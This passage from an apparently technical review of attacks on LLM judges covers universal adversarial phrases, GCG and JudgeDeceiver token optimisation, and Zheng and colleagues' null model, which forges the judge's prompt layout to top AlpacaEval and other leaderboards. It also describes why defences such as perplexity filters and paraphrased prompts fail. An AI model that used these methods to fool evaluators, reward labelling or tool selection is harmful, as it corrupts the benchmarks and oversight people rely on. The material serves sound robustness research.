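| TopicalChat, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 3.50 → 1.07 | 50.0% → 53.9% | 3.50 → 3.16 |
| TopicalChat, continuity | uncertain | uncertain | 50.0% → 54.1% | 3.50 → 3.12 |

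The two cells are uncertain because the published results mistakenly give FlanT5-xl and GPT-3.5 identical numbers for continuity. Each of these numbers could be an average of whole-number grades over the 48 test dialogues. GPT-3.5 gave whole-number grades and FlanT5-xl did not, so the numbers probably belong to GPT-3.5.

Accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain why the attack works better when the judge scores than when it compares. On overall quality in TopicalChat, FlanT5-xl's comparisons and scores had similar rank correlations with human ratings, at 0.388 and 0.362, yet the attack brought the average rank to 1.07 when the judge scored and only to 3.16 when it compared. Accuracy may still contribute to the gap in SummEval, where the correlations for overall quality were 0.546 for comparisons and 0.246 for scores, because a more accurate judge might be harder to fool.

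The pairwise phrase's small effect on SummEval was also uneven. When the altered summary came from one of the two systems used in the search and the competing summary came from another system, the altered summary's win probability rose from 51.7% to 55.9%. When the altered summary came from the other system instead, its win probability fell from 48.3% to 47.5%.

### An explanation that did not survive its test

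Raina and colleagues suggested that having the judge compare the summaries in both orders protects it, because the same phrase must make the judge more likely to answer "A" when the altered summary comes first and less likely to do so when it comes second.

The researchers tested this idea by removing the conflict. In one new search the altered summary always came first, and in another it always came second, so each phrase only had to shift the judge's choice in one direction. If the conflict were the main obstacle, these phrases should have come much closer to rank 1.

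| Position of the altered summary | Win probability, no phrase | Best win probability reported | Average rank at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, averaged | 50.0% | 54.5% (three words) | 6.97 |
| Always first | 41.5% | 50.0% (one word) | 6.17 |
| Always second | 58.5% | 62.6% (four words) | 7.06 |

The best phrase for the first position did only somewhat better than the two-order phrase, and the best phrase for the second position did no better. Raina and colleagues concluded that some other feature of comparison must provide much of the protection, but they did not identify it. The column without a phrase shows that FlanT5-xl tended to prefer whichever summary came second.

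They also offered a more general explanation. In absolute scoring, the attacker only needs to find some kind of unfamiliar text that the judge happens to grade highly. In a comparison, the judge also sees an unaltered rival text, and the phrase has to win regardless of what that text contains. This is plausible, but no experiment isolates it. The distance between phrase and verdict does not seem to be the explanation, since a phrase added to the second summary is closer to the verdict but gained less than one added to the first.

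Later studies disagree on whether pairwise judges are more robust than scoring judges. In their RobustJudge tests, Li and colleagues found that pairwise judges failed less often but were only partly protected. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found the reverse. They added distractor features, which a judge favors but which do not make a response better. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores.

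The two findings can both be right. When a judge compares two similar answers, a slight stylistic change may be enough to reverse its preference but too small to change a grade. The four-word phrases, by contrast, drove nearly every grade toward the top of the scale. The attack success of a readable flourish and that of an optimized sequence are therefore separate measurements, and a judge that resists one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to the other.

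Raina and colleagues recommend having the judge compare texts instead of scoring them as a defense, even though comparison takes more computation. Ranking 16 summaries takes 16 gradings with absolute scoring and 240 comparisons when every pair runs in both orders. Their evidence supports this defense against greedy search over English words, but does not cover an attacker who uses gradients to optimize against a pairwise judge from the start.

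### When a longer phrase does worse

For overall quality on SummEval, the pairwise search produced this sequence:

| Words in phrase | Win probability | Average rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 8.50 |
| 1 | 52.8% | 7.48 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 9.75 |
| 3 | 54.5% | 6.97 |
| 4 | 51.3% | 7.96 |

The altered summary did worse with a two-word phrase than with no phrase. The three-word phrase did a whole rank better than the four-word phrase, so reporting only the four-word result would have understated the attack.

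The algorithm resets the best score to zero at the start of each round, so it had to add a word even when doing so lowered the score, as in the toy search and the attack on UniEval.

Chance can add to the problem. Out of 20,000 words, the one with the highest average on a few dozen texts probably owes part of its lead to luck, which won't carry over to new texts. In the pseudocode, each round draws one response at random for each context and grades only that, which leaves even fewer texts per word. Raina and colleagues report results on the test passages but not the averages that guided the search, so we can't tell whether every possible second word would have made the phrase less effective or whether the search picked one that only seemed to help.

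The first and third words of the phrase are the capital letter E. Its rank improved each time the phrase ended in that letter and worsened each time it ended in something else. The search that always placed the altered summary first also began with an E, and its win probability fell when a longer word followed. All four pairwise phrases from the main experiment contain the word "answer". These words look more like parts of an answer form than praise, although they moved the verdict only slightly.

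An attacker can fix most of this with small changes, such as stopping when no word improves the phrase, keeping several partial phrases instead of one, and choosing the final length on texts that the search did not use. A tester who wants a fair estimate of the risk should do the same, because a poorly run search makes a judge look safer than it is. Raina and colleagues found that shorter phrases were sometimes more effective when transferred to another model.

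### Gradients made the best phrases worse

Raina and colleagues then tried to improve their finished phrases with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that requires white-box access because it uses the judge's gradients to pick promising token swaps. They started from the four-word phrases for overall quality and kept GCG's default settings.

| Starting phrase | Average rank before | Average rank after |
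|---|---|---|
| SummEval, scoring | 1.03 | 2.42 |
| TopicalChat, scoring | 1.07 | 3.56 |
| SummEval, comparing | 7.96 | 7.88 |
| TopicalChat, comparing | 3.16 | 3.18 |

The pairwise phrases barely changed, but the scoring phrases got much worse. On TopicalChat, responses with the refined phrase scored slightly below the 3.50 that a response gets without a phrase.

Raina and colleagues remark that a decline is perhaps to be expected for phrases that are already well optimized. Such phrases leave little room for improvement, but that does not explain a loss, because a search that measures average rank and keeps the best phrase so far cannot finish with a worse one on the texts it searches. Either these runs did not keep the best phrase, or they optimized something other than average rank, or the new tokens fitted the search texts and failed on the test texts. The published results do not show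 which explanation is correct.

The failure is therefore evidence about one way of using gradients, with default settings and a phrase that already scored near the top of the scale. GCG's failure to improve the pairwise phrases is more surprising, because they had far more room to improve.

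## Using gradients to make a pairwise judge choose one response

Gradients have helped attackers make a pairwise judge choose one particular response to one particular question. In the most successful of these experiments, responses that ended in a 20-token sequence won about 90% of their comparisons. Gradients did not help Raina and colleagues, who wanted one short phrase that would work on any response.

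### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) as a way to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chat model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They append a suffix to the user's request and look for tokens that make the model likely to begin its reply with words such as "Sure, here is". The search minimizes a quantity called the loss:

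loss = −log P(target text)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target text and 2.3 if the probability is 10%. In an attack on a judge, the target text is the verdict the attacker wants.

Unlike the greedy word search, GCG starts with a complete sequence and can replace any token in it. For a sequence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to replace one token. Testing them all at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to test.

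A gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in a number, but tokens are not numbers. GCG therefore represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model multiplies this list by its table of embeddings, the sets of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Because this is ordinary multiplication, software with access to the model's weights can compute a number g for each token in the vocabulary, which measures how the loss would change if that token's entry rose slightly.

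Replacing a token lowers the old token's entry from 1 to 0 and raises the new token's entry from 0 to 1. The estimate is therefore

estimated new loss = current loss + g(new token) − g(old token)

One step of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute g for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the sequence.
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most negative g.
3. Draw a random sample of B swaps from these lists. Each swap changes one token at one position.
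4. Run the model on each of the B altered sequences and compute the actual loss.
5. Keep the altered sequence with the lowest loss.

The search repeats this step for a fixed number of rounds.

### One swap with numbers

Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, the model represents each one by a single number u instead of thousands, and the loss at one position is (u − 1)² + 0.5. The current token is "river", with u = 0, so the loss is 1.5 and the judge gives the wanted verdict a probability of 22%. The slope of the loss at u = 0 is −2, so each token's g is −2 times that token's u.

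| Token | u | g | Estimated loss | Actual loss | Probability of the wanted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river (current) | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 22% |
| amber | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 6% |
| ticket | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 47% |
| maple | 1.2 | −2.4 | −0.90 | 0.54 | 58% |
| seven | 3.0 | −6.0 | −4.50 | 4.50 | 1% |

With k = 2, the search lists "seven" and "maple", tests both and keeps "maple". An attacker who relied on the estimate alone would have chosen "seven" and cut the probability from 22% to 1%. The estimate for "seven" must be wrong because it is below 0, and the negative logarithm of a probability can't be. The gradient gives the slope at the current token, but a swap moves far from that point, and in this example the loss starts rising again once u passes 1.

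The exact test in step 4 corrects such errors only if the sample contains something better. As published, the algorithm keeps the best sequence in the sample without checking that it beats the current one. With k = 1, it would have tested only "seven" and switched to it. The algorithm is most likely to switch to a worse sequence when the current one is already good and nearly every swap makes it worse. That may be why GCG worsened the best phrases found by Raina and colleagues.

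GCG also benefits from choosing the position by testing. An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the same gradient but picks one position before testing any replacements, so it wastes a step if the token there is already a good one. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and tried to make the chat model Vicuna produce exact target strings. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%.

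The gradient's own contribution is less clear. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares gradients with a random signal in attacks on AI agents and suggests that the loss may be too irregular for gradients to help much more than broad random exploration.

### Stand-ins for unknown competitors

Shi and colleagues adapted GCG to judges in an attack called JudgeDeceiver. The attacker picks one question and one response to it in advance, and knows the judge's prompt but not the competing responses. Without those responses, the attacker lacks the complete input that a gradient search needs to compute a loss.

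The attacker therefore generates stand-ins for the competitors, which Shi and colleagues call shadow responses. The attacker writes an instruction asking for a concise and accurate answer and has GPT-4 rephrase it in several ways. A language model then answers the question once under each version. Shi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because it was popular and easy to access. The rephrasing is meant to vary the stand-ins, since a sequence tuned against only one competitor might depend on peculiarities of its text.

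The attacker optimizes a token sequence at the end of the response they want the judge to choose. During the search, the judge's prompt contains this response and one or more stand-ins for the competing responses. The main experiments used the target judge for the search, so the attacker had white-box access.

### Three losses

JudgeDeceiver minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = α × verdict loss + β × option loss + λ × perplexity loss

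The verdict loss is the negative log-probability of a whole sentence, such as "Output (B) is the better one". The attacker computes the sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

The option loss is the negative log-probability of the one token that names the winner, here "B". The verdict loss already includes that token, but the search can also reduce the verdict loss by making the rest of the sentence more likely. Suppose the sentence has seven tokens, and the judge gives "B" a probability of 0.2 and each of the other six a probability of 0.9. A swap that raises those six to 0.99 lowers the verdict loss by 0.57, while a swap that raises "B" to 0.3 lowers it by only 0.41, so the search would pick the first swap even though it doesn't make "B" more likely. With the option loss added at equal weight, the second swap lowers the total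 by 0.81, so the search picks it instead.

The perplexity loss is the perplexity of the optimized sequence under the judge. Xu and Parhi explain that it is meant to get the sequence past filters for improbable text. Perplexity is not a logarithm, so it can be far larger than the other two losses. A sequence with a perplexity of 10,000 adds 10,000 × λ to the total, while the verdict and option losses are usually in single digits. The weight λ therefore has to be small, or the search will produce fluent text that doesn't affect the verdict.

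### Training in every position

The attacker doesn't know where the response will appear in the judge's prompt, so the search tries every position. When the judge compares two responses, the search computes the total loss once with the attacker's response as Output (A) and once with it as Output (B), changing the target sentence to match, and adds the two losses.

Because the losses are logarithms, the search concentrates on the position where the response is losing. If the judge chooses the response with a probability of 0.99 in the first position and 0.01 in the second, the same small increase in the wanted verdict's logit lowers the loss 99 times as much in the second position as in the first. A sequence can't make up for failing in one position by doing better in the other.

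The search starts with one set of stand-ins. Once the sequence wins in every position against that set, the search adds another and optimizes against both. Zou and colleagues used the same gradual schedule to find one suffix for many requests. The search ends when the sequence beats the last set or the rounds run out.

### Results on two judges

Shi and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter judges from 2023, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B. They hand-picked ten questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and ten from LLMBar. LLMBar tests whether a judge can distinguish a response that follows the instruction from one that only looks good. The sequences were 20 tokens long, and each search ran for up to 600 rounds.

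For each question, the researchers compared the attacker's response with 50 others in both orders. These 50 came from ten language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, so most of the competitors came from models that had not written any stand-ins. The first version of the JudgeDeceiver paper, from March 2024, gives these results:

| Judge | Questions | Success, average of both orders | Success in both orders |
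|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | MT-Bench | 89.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | LLMBar | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LLMBar | 93.2% | 86.6% |

Without a sequence, the judges rejected the attacker's response in 85.7% to 99.5% of comparisons. Each row covers 1,000 verdicts but only ten questions, which Shi and colleagues chose themselves, so results for other questions could be quite different.

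Some questions also gave the attacker an advantage. On one LLMBar question, Mistral-7B chose the wrong response half the time without any attack. On one MT-Bench question, the attacker's response was noticeably longer than the competing responses, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the judges favored it for its length.

The final version, published at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2024, applies the attack to three practical tasks. In search, the judge picks the best web page for a query. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, it labels the preferred response. In tool selection, it chooses a software tool for an assistant based on the tools' descriptions, so a developer could hide a sequence in their own tool's description. Shi and colleagues report that the attack works in all three tasks and that the filters they tried, including two based on perplexity,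 are not enough to stop it.

### Winning in only one order

Shi and colleagues compared JudgeDeceiver with plain GCG and with a handwritten sentence praising the response for meeting the instruction. Plain GCG succeeded in about 30% of comparisons on OpenChat-3.5 and 40% on Mistral-7B. The handwritten sentence succeeded in about 10% and 20%, respectively.

Those averages make both alternatives look stronger than they were. A response that wins in one order and loses in the other counts as half a success, so

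share that wins in exactly one order = 2 × (average success − success in both orders)

On Mistral-7B with the MT-Bench questions, plain GCG had an average success rate of 38% across the two orders but won in both orders for only 8.6% of pairs. It therefore won in exactly one order for 58.8% of pairs. By the same calculation, JudgeDeceiver won in exactly one order for 14.8% of pairs.

The handwritten sentence did even worse. With Mistral-7B and the LLMBar questions, its average success was 18.8%, and it won in both orders for only 0.2% of pairs. It won in exactly one order for 37.2% of pairs, but the judge's ordinary preference for one position could explain most of those wins. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, studied this preference in 15 judges and found that it is not due to chance. It also varies between judges and tasks, so a tester has to measure it on each judge.

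JudgeDeceiver's results are further evidence that comparing responses in both orders does not by itself protect a judge. The attack won in both orders for at least about four-fifths of pairs, whereas the phrases Raina and colleagues found barely moved FlanT5-xl's pairwise verdicts. JudgeDeceiver's attacker had 20 tokens instead of four English words, and each sequence had to help only one response. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. Gradients alone are unlikely to explain the difference, since GCG barely changed the results of those phrases.

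### Which parts of JudgeDeceiver matter

Shi and colleagues changed parts of JudgeDeceiver one at a time on a single question, with Mistral-7B as the judge. By default, the method places the sequence after the response and starts the search from the word "correct" repeated 20 times.

| Change | Success, average of both orders | Success in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% |
| No verdict loss | 87% | 78% |
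| No option loss | 84% | 72% |
| No perplexity loss | 98% | 96% |
| Start from 20 exclamation marks | 70% | 40% |
| Start from the handwritten sentence | 81% | 62% |
| Sequence before the response | 94% | 90% |
| Sequences before and after the response | 95% | 90% |

With 50 competitors and two orders, a single verdict changes average success by one percentage point. The differences between placements are therefore too small to rank them, but the attack clearly doesn't depend on the sequence being next to the end of the response. Adding the perplexity loss also barely reduced success on this question. In Shi and colleagues' example, the sequence found with this loss consisted mostly of ordinary words in a meaningless order, while the one found without it contained fragments of code and stray symbols.

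Removing either the verdict loss or the option loss lowered the success rate more, especially when the response had to win in both orders. However, GCG samples its swaps at random, so a second run could end with a different sequence and success rate. Gaps of 10 to 13 points on one question are suggestive, but confirming them would take repeated runs.

Changing the starting text made the largest difference. Success in both orders fell from 94% to 40% when the search started from exclamation marks, the usual starting point for GCG. Shi and colleagues think the perplexity loss slows this search by first pushing it to turn the punctuation into words. The handwritten sentence had the lowest loss at the start and improved fastest, but it led to a worse final result than starting from "correct". (The paper gives its success in both orders as 78% in the discussion but 62% in the results table.) A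 tester who tries only one starting text may badly underestimate how vulnerable a judge is.

JudgeDeceiver worked less well when the judge saw more candidates than were used in training. Trained with four candidates (the attacker's response and three stand-ins), it succeeded 99%, 100% and 98% of the time when the judge later saw two, three and four candidates. When the judge saw five, the success rate fell to 79%, still far above the 20% expected from a random choice. Training with five candidates brought it back to at least 99%. An attacker who doesn't know the number of competitors would therefore do better to train with more candidates than the judge is likely to see, though this takes more computing time and memory.

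Plain GCG did as well as JudgeDeceiver when it trained with four candidates and the judge saw two or three. The extra losses therefore help less than the main results suggest. Further evidence is that JudgeDeceiver still succeeded in 84% of comparisons on this question without the option loss, when its objective was close to that of plain GCG. Training in every position may explain much of JudgeDeceiver's remaining advantage, because plain GCG so often won in only one order. Shi and colleagues did not test JudgeDeceiver without training in every position.

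### Targeting the verdict or the justification

Some judges write a justification along with their verdict, which gives an attacker another target. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, used GCG to attack both the verdict and the justification. Their judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct, two open models with 3 billion parameters. They took questions and responses from MT-Bench comparisons that humans had already judged, and appended the suffix to answer B.

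Their attack on the verdict looks for the suffix that maximizes

P(verdict is B) − P(verdict is A)

For a single comparison, the difference in probabilities and JudgeDeceiver's option loss, which uses a logarithm, should lead GCG to nearly the same swaps. If A and B are the only likely verdicts, both objectives improve whenever B's logit rises relative to A's, so they rank the candidates the same way. They differ when an attacker adds up several comparisons. If the judge chooses the response with a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, the difference in probabilities gives both orders equal weight, while the logarithm gives nearly all the weight to the order where the response is losing. The logarithm is therefore better for finding a sequence that wins in both orders.

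Their attack on the justification uses a list of positive words, such as "coherent" and "accurate", and a list of negative ones, such as "incorrect" and "irrelevant". It maximizes

sum of P(each positive word appears) − sum of P(each negative word appears) + P(verdict is B)

The table gives the share of attempts in which the judge changed its verdict to B:

| Text appended to answer B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
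|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Tokens of successful suffixes, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten instruction or persuasion | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Suffix optimized for the justification | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Suffix optimized for the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

Many similar studies lack the two controls at the top of the table. Random text changed almost no verdicts, so the optimized suffixes did not work merely by making the answer longer or stranger. Shuffling the tokens in suffixes that had worked removed nearly all of their effect, so the judges were responding to particular sequences and not just to the presence of certain tokens, such as words of praise.

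Maloyan and colleagues attribute the weaker result of the attack on the justification to its more complex objective. Their measure of success also put that attack at a disadvantage, because they counted only changes of verdict, which just one term of the objective concerns. A suffix could fill the justification with praise for answer B and still count as a failure if the judge chose A. The 15% to 17% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker can distort a judge's reasons, which matters when people read those reasons to check the verdict.

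### Why success rates differ so much

JudgeDeceiver won about 90% of comparisons in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, but changed only about 23% of verdicts when Maloyan and colleagues ran it. The two groups may have run different attacks under the same name, which could explain part of the difference. Maloyan and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver as a universal template that needs neither the judge's internal parameters nor a separate search for each case. The algorithm Shi and colleagues published uses the judge's gradients and runs a separate search for each question and response. If Maloyan and colleagues applied one template to many questions, they attempted a much harder task, and their result is not evidence that the original success rates were wrong.

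Differences in how the two studies counted successes explain little of the gap. Shi and colleagues counted every comparison that the attacker's response won, including any it would have won without a sequence, whereas Maloyan and colleagues counted changed verdicts. But the attacker's response won at most 14.3% of the comparisons without a sequence. Excluding those comparisons would lower the highest success rate only from 93.2% to about 92%.

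The studies handled answer order differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Shi and colleagues averaged over both orders. Maloyan and colleagues did not swap the answers, so some of their suffixes might fail if the attacked answer came first, and nobody knows how many of their attacks would still succeed with the order swapped. Their 31% to 32% success rate is best compared with a rate measured in a single order.

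Attacks succeeded much less often against the 3-billion-parameter judges than against the 7-billion-parameter ones. The smaller judges are also newer, come from other developers and were tested on different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Differences in search effort may also have contributed, since a search with fewer rounds, fewer tested swaps or a poor starting text finds weaker sequences.

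Success rates vary almost as much for the handwritten controls as for the optimized attacks. Handwritten text succeeded in about 5% of attempts for Maloyan and colleagues and 10% to 20% for Shi and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that basic handwritten injections succeeded in 29.8% to 66.7% of attempts, depending on the judge. In their RobustJudge tests, Li and colleagues found that some simple attacks, including one that supplies fake reasoning, worked consistently across several tasks and judges. The wording must matter a great deal, because a sentence that praises a response is a different attack from a forged evaluation. The finding that optimized sequences beat handwritten ones therefore applies only to the handwritten texts used in each study. A tester should try several of the strongest known handwritten attacks before concluding that a judge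 is vulnerable mainly to optimized ones.

Research on jailbreaks has a similar problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that succeeded in 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when success was judged by a fixed rule. When ChatGPT judged success instead, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking of the two models. A pairwise verdict is easier to interpret than a chat model's reply, so such disagreement is less likely for pairwise judges. But success rates from two studies of judges are comparable only if both studies used the same questions and competing responses, tested both orders of the responses, and used the same amount of computation for the search.

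## Random search against a judge reached through queries

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still improve a sequence through random search, which changes a token at random, queries the judge, and keeps the change if it helps. This requires access only to the judge's log-probabilities. Zheng and colleagues used random search to strengthen their null model, which gives the same answer to every question.

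### How the search works

As in the gradient attacks, the loss is the negative log-probability of the verdict the attacker wants. The string has to work on questions the attacker has not seen, and in either position, so the search adds up the losses over several training questions in both orders:

total loss = sum over questions and orders of −log P(the attacker's response wins)

The search goes as follows:

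1. Start with a sequence of fixed length.
2. Pick one position at random and put a random token from the vocabulary there. (Some versions change several tokens at once.)
3. Query the judge with the new sequence on every training question, in both orders.
4. Keep the new token if the total loss is no higher than the lowest so far. Otherwise restore the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

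After each test, random search decides whether to keep the change, while the greedy word search tests the whole vocabulary before it adds a word. Unlike GCG, random search can't move to a sequence that does worse on the training questions, because it compares each change with the best result so far.

Suppose there are two training questions, and the judge gives the attacker's response these probabilities of winning:

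| Sequence | Question 1, first | Question 1, second | Question 2, first | Question 2, second | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 10.82 |
| Change A | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 10.64 |
| Change B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 11.42 |

The search keeps change A, although the response still loses all four comparisons. It rejects change B, which wins one comparison but makes two others much harder to win. An attacker who saw only the verdicts could not tell change A from the current sequence and would prefer change B.

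The verdict alone is least useful at the start, when the response loses every comparison. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, Zheng and colleagues' starting text won 0.0% of comparisons when they counted only verdicts, and its average probability of winning was 0.2%. A search using only verdicts would have had no way to tell which changes helped. Sampling the verdict repeatedly would hardly have helped, since a response with a 0.2% chance of winning loses 20 samples in a row 96% of the time.

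### One answer to every question

Zheng and colleagues first had ChatGPT write persuasive texts for the null model to return, such as claims that the response met every criterion. These texts had a win rate of less than 1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge.

They then wrote an answer that copies the layout of the judge's prompt. It contains a forged question that asks for no output, followed by two empty answers to that question. When the null model's answer comes second, the judge seems to compare the two empty answers and pick the first, which carries the null model's label. When the null model's answer comes first, the competitor's real answer appears after the forged question and seems to violate its request for no output.

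On Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, the judge normally writes an explanation before its verdict. The handwritten text for Arena-Hard-Auto instructs it to skip the explanation, and the text for MT-Bench instructs it to give the rating first. This probably also helps the search, because the attacker can then read the verdict's probability near the start of the reply.

The searched part is a prefix placed before the handwritten text. Zheng and colleagues treated the benchmark questions as secret and took their training questions from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They used 10 questions and 384 steps for AlpacaEval 2.0, and fewer of both for the other two benchmarks, so each search took at most a few thousand queries. The table compares the null model with the best verified model on each benchmark before October 2024:

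| Benchmark | Best verified model | Handwritten answer | With searched prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an unverified community entry had a length-controlled win rate of 78.5%, higher than the handwritten answer's but lower than the prefixed version's.

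The length-controlled rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. AlpacaEval's developers added it because judges tend to favor long answers. The null model's handwritten answer is short, so the correction raised its win rate by 17 points. Testers should also look at the raw rate, because a correction meant to stop one kind of gaming can reward another.

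### How much the search contributed

On GPT-4, most of the null model's success came from the handwritten text. The searched prefix added 9.7 points to the length-controlled win rate, although it added 17.4 points to the raw rate and 15.8 points on Arena-Hard-Auto. On open judges, the handwritten text achieved almost nothing without the search. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

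| Judge | Handwritten answer | With searched prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% |

For comparison, GPT-3.5's real answers had a win rate of 48.1% with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 30.5% with Llama-3-70B.

The searches against the Llama judges ran for 8,192 steps, about 21 times as many as the search against GPT-4. A longer search against GPT-4 might have gained more than 9.7 points. A low score for a handwritten attack is also weak evidence that a judge will resist search. On Llama-3-70B, the score rose from 0.4% with the handwritten attack to 95.1% after search.

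It is less certain that the search alone could have succeeded on the Llama judges. Every reported search on them started from the handwritten text, which rarely won on its own but might have made the judges easier to sway. A search from meaningless text of the same length would have settled this.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the handwritten text worked better on GPT-4 because GPT-4 is better at following instructions, including forged ones. In their tests, the text's loss was lower on judges that followed instructions better. If they are right, replacing a judge with a more capable one could make this kind of forgery more effective. However, the trend comes from only a handful of judges, which also differ in many other ways.

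### An optimized suffix alone failed on GPT-4

Zheng and colleagues also ran random search on GPT-4 without the forged question and answers. The loss barely fell, and they concluded that an optimized suffix alone is ineffective. They then adapted two earlier attacks, JudgeDeceiver and the universal phrase of Raina and colleagues, to the null model. Both had win rates of 0.0%.

Those zeros don't show that the original attacks fail on GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues used random search in place of the greedy search in one attack and the gradient search in the other. More importantly, both original attacks add a string to a response that at least addresses the question, while a null model's response has to beat a good answer without addressing the question at all.

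The forged text also had to be fairly elaborate. A simple version had a length-controlled win rate of 16.9% and a medium-complexity version 38.8%, compared with 76.8% for the full version. So on GPT-4, the search improved a text that already worked but could not find one from scratch. One likely reason is that 384 random changes cover a tiny fraction of the possible replacements.

For an attacker who wants a high rank, adding adversarial text to real answers is easier than using a null model. Zheng and colleagues appended their text to GPT-3.5's answers and tested the result on the Llama judges. The win rate was high early in the search and later passed 90%. Such an entry would also look more plausible to a person who checked a few answers.

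### Keeping the prompt or the questions secret

A benchmark's developers could publish a paraphrase of the judge's prompt and keep the real one private. Zheng and colleagues tested this defense with Llama-3-8B as the judge. They had ChatGPT rewrite the official AlpacaEval 2.0 template in four ways, ran the search using only those rewrites, and tried the result on the official template. Its length-controlled win rate was 92.1%, which was 3.3 points lower than when the search used the official template itself. The raw win rate fell from 86.3% to 80.2%.

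This rules out light paraphrasing as a defense. But all four rewrites kept the official template's headings, field names, answer labels and order, which are the parts the handwritten text imitates. The experiment therefore does not show how well the attack would work against a private prompt with a different layout.

Keeping the test questions secret did not help much either. When the search used the test questions, the length-controlled win rate was 99.8% with Llama-3-8B and 99.4% with Llama-3-70B, only about four points higher than with other questions. AlpacaEval's questions are public, so a real attacker could have used them.

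Zheng and colleagues tried three other defenses on GPT-4, using the handwritten answer without a prefix. A perplexity filter did not catch it. A reminder to prioritize the first instruction cut the length-controlled win rate from 76.8% to 62.5%. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in a text, cut the win rate almost to zero when it inserted or swapped 20% of the characters. But altering just 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's ordinary answers also brought their win rate close to zero, so a leaderboard could not use this defense.

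### What has changed on the benchmarks

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4-1106-Preview, the judge used in these tests. According to a user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*, the company shut it down on March 26, 2026, although a later notice gave the date as October 23. Nobody can repeat the GPT-4 experiments through OpenAI's public interface anymore, and new AlpacaEval 2.0 results from another judge are not directly comparable with the old ones.

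GPT-4.1 is one of the judges for Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark from spring 2025. OpenAI plans to shut the model down on January 14, 2027. Developers will have to replace it, and they can't assume that a robustness test of GPT-4.1 applies to the new judge.

Replacing the judge may stop a string optimized against the previous one from working. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the win rate of the null model with the searched prefix fell from 86.5% to 0.4%. An attacker who can query the new judge could run the search again.

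The rules for submitting results also matter. In 2024, AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* asked contributors to run the judge on their own model's answers and submit the results. Under such a rule, maintainers do not see how many times a contributor queried the judge or how many versions of an answer they tried. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, one of the null-model researchers, posting as xszheng2020 (2024), openly asked the maintainers to add the null model to the leaderboard. The maintainers merged the request on October 23, 2024.

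### How searched attacks rank against handwritten ones

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack in RobustJudge. The first version of their framework covered 15 attacks and 7 defenses, and the latest covers the same number of attacks and 8 defenses. Eight of the attacks are fixed texts or simple edits. The other seven use a search, and they fall into two groups:

- In PAIR, TAP and AdvEval, a language model repeatedly rewrites the response, using feedback from the judge. The results are ordinary prose.
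- GCG, AutoDAN, the greedy word search and the null-model attack optimize tokens or words. AutoDAN evolves its text with a genetic algorithm.

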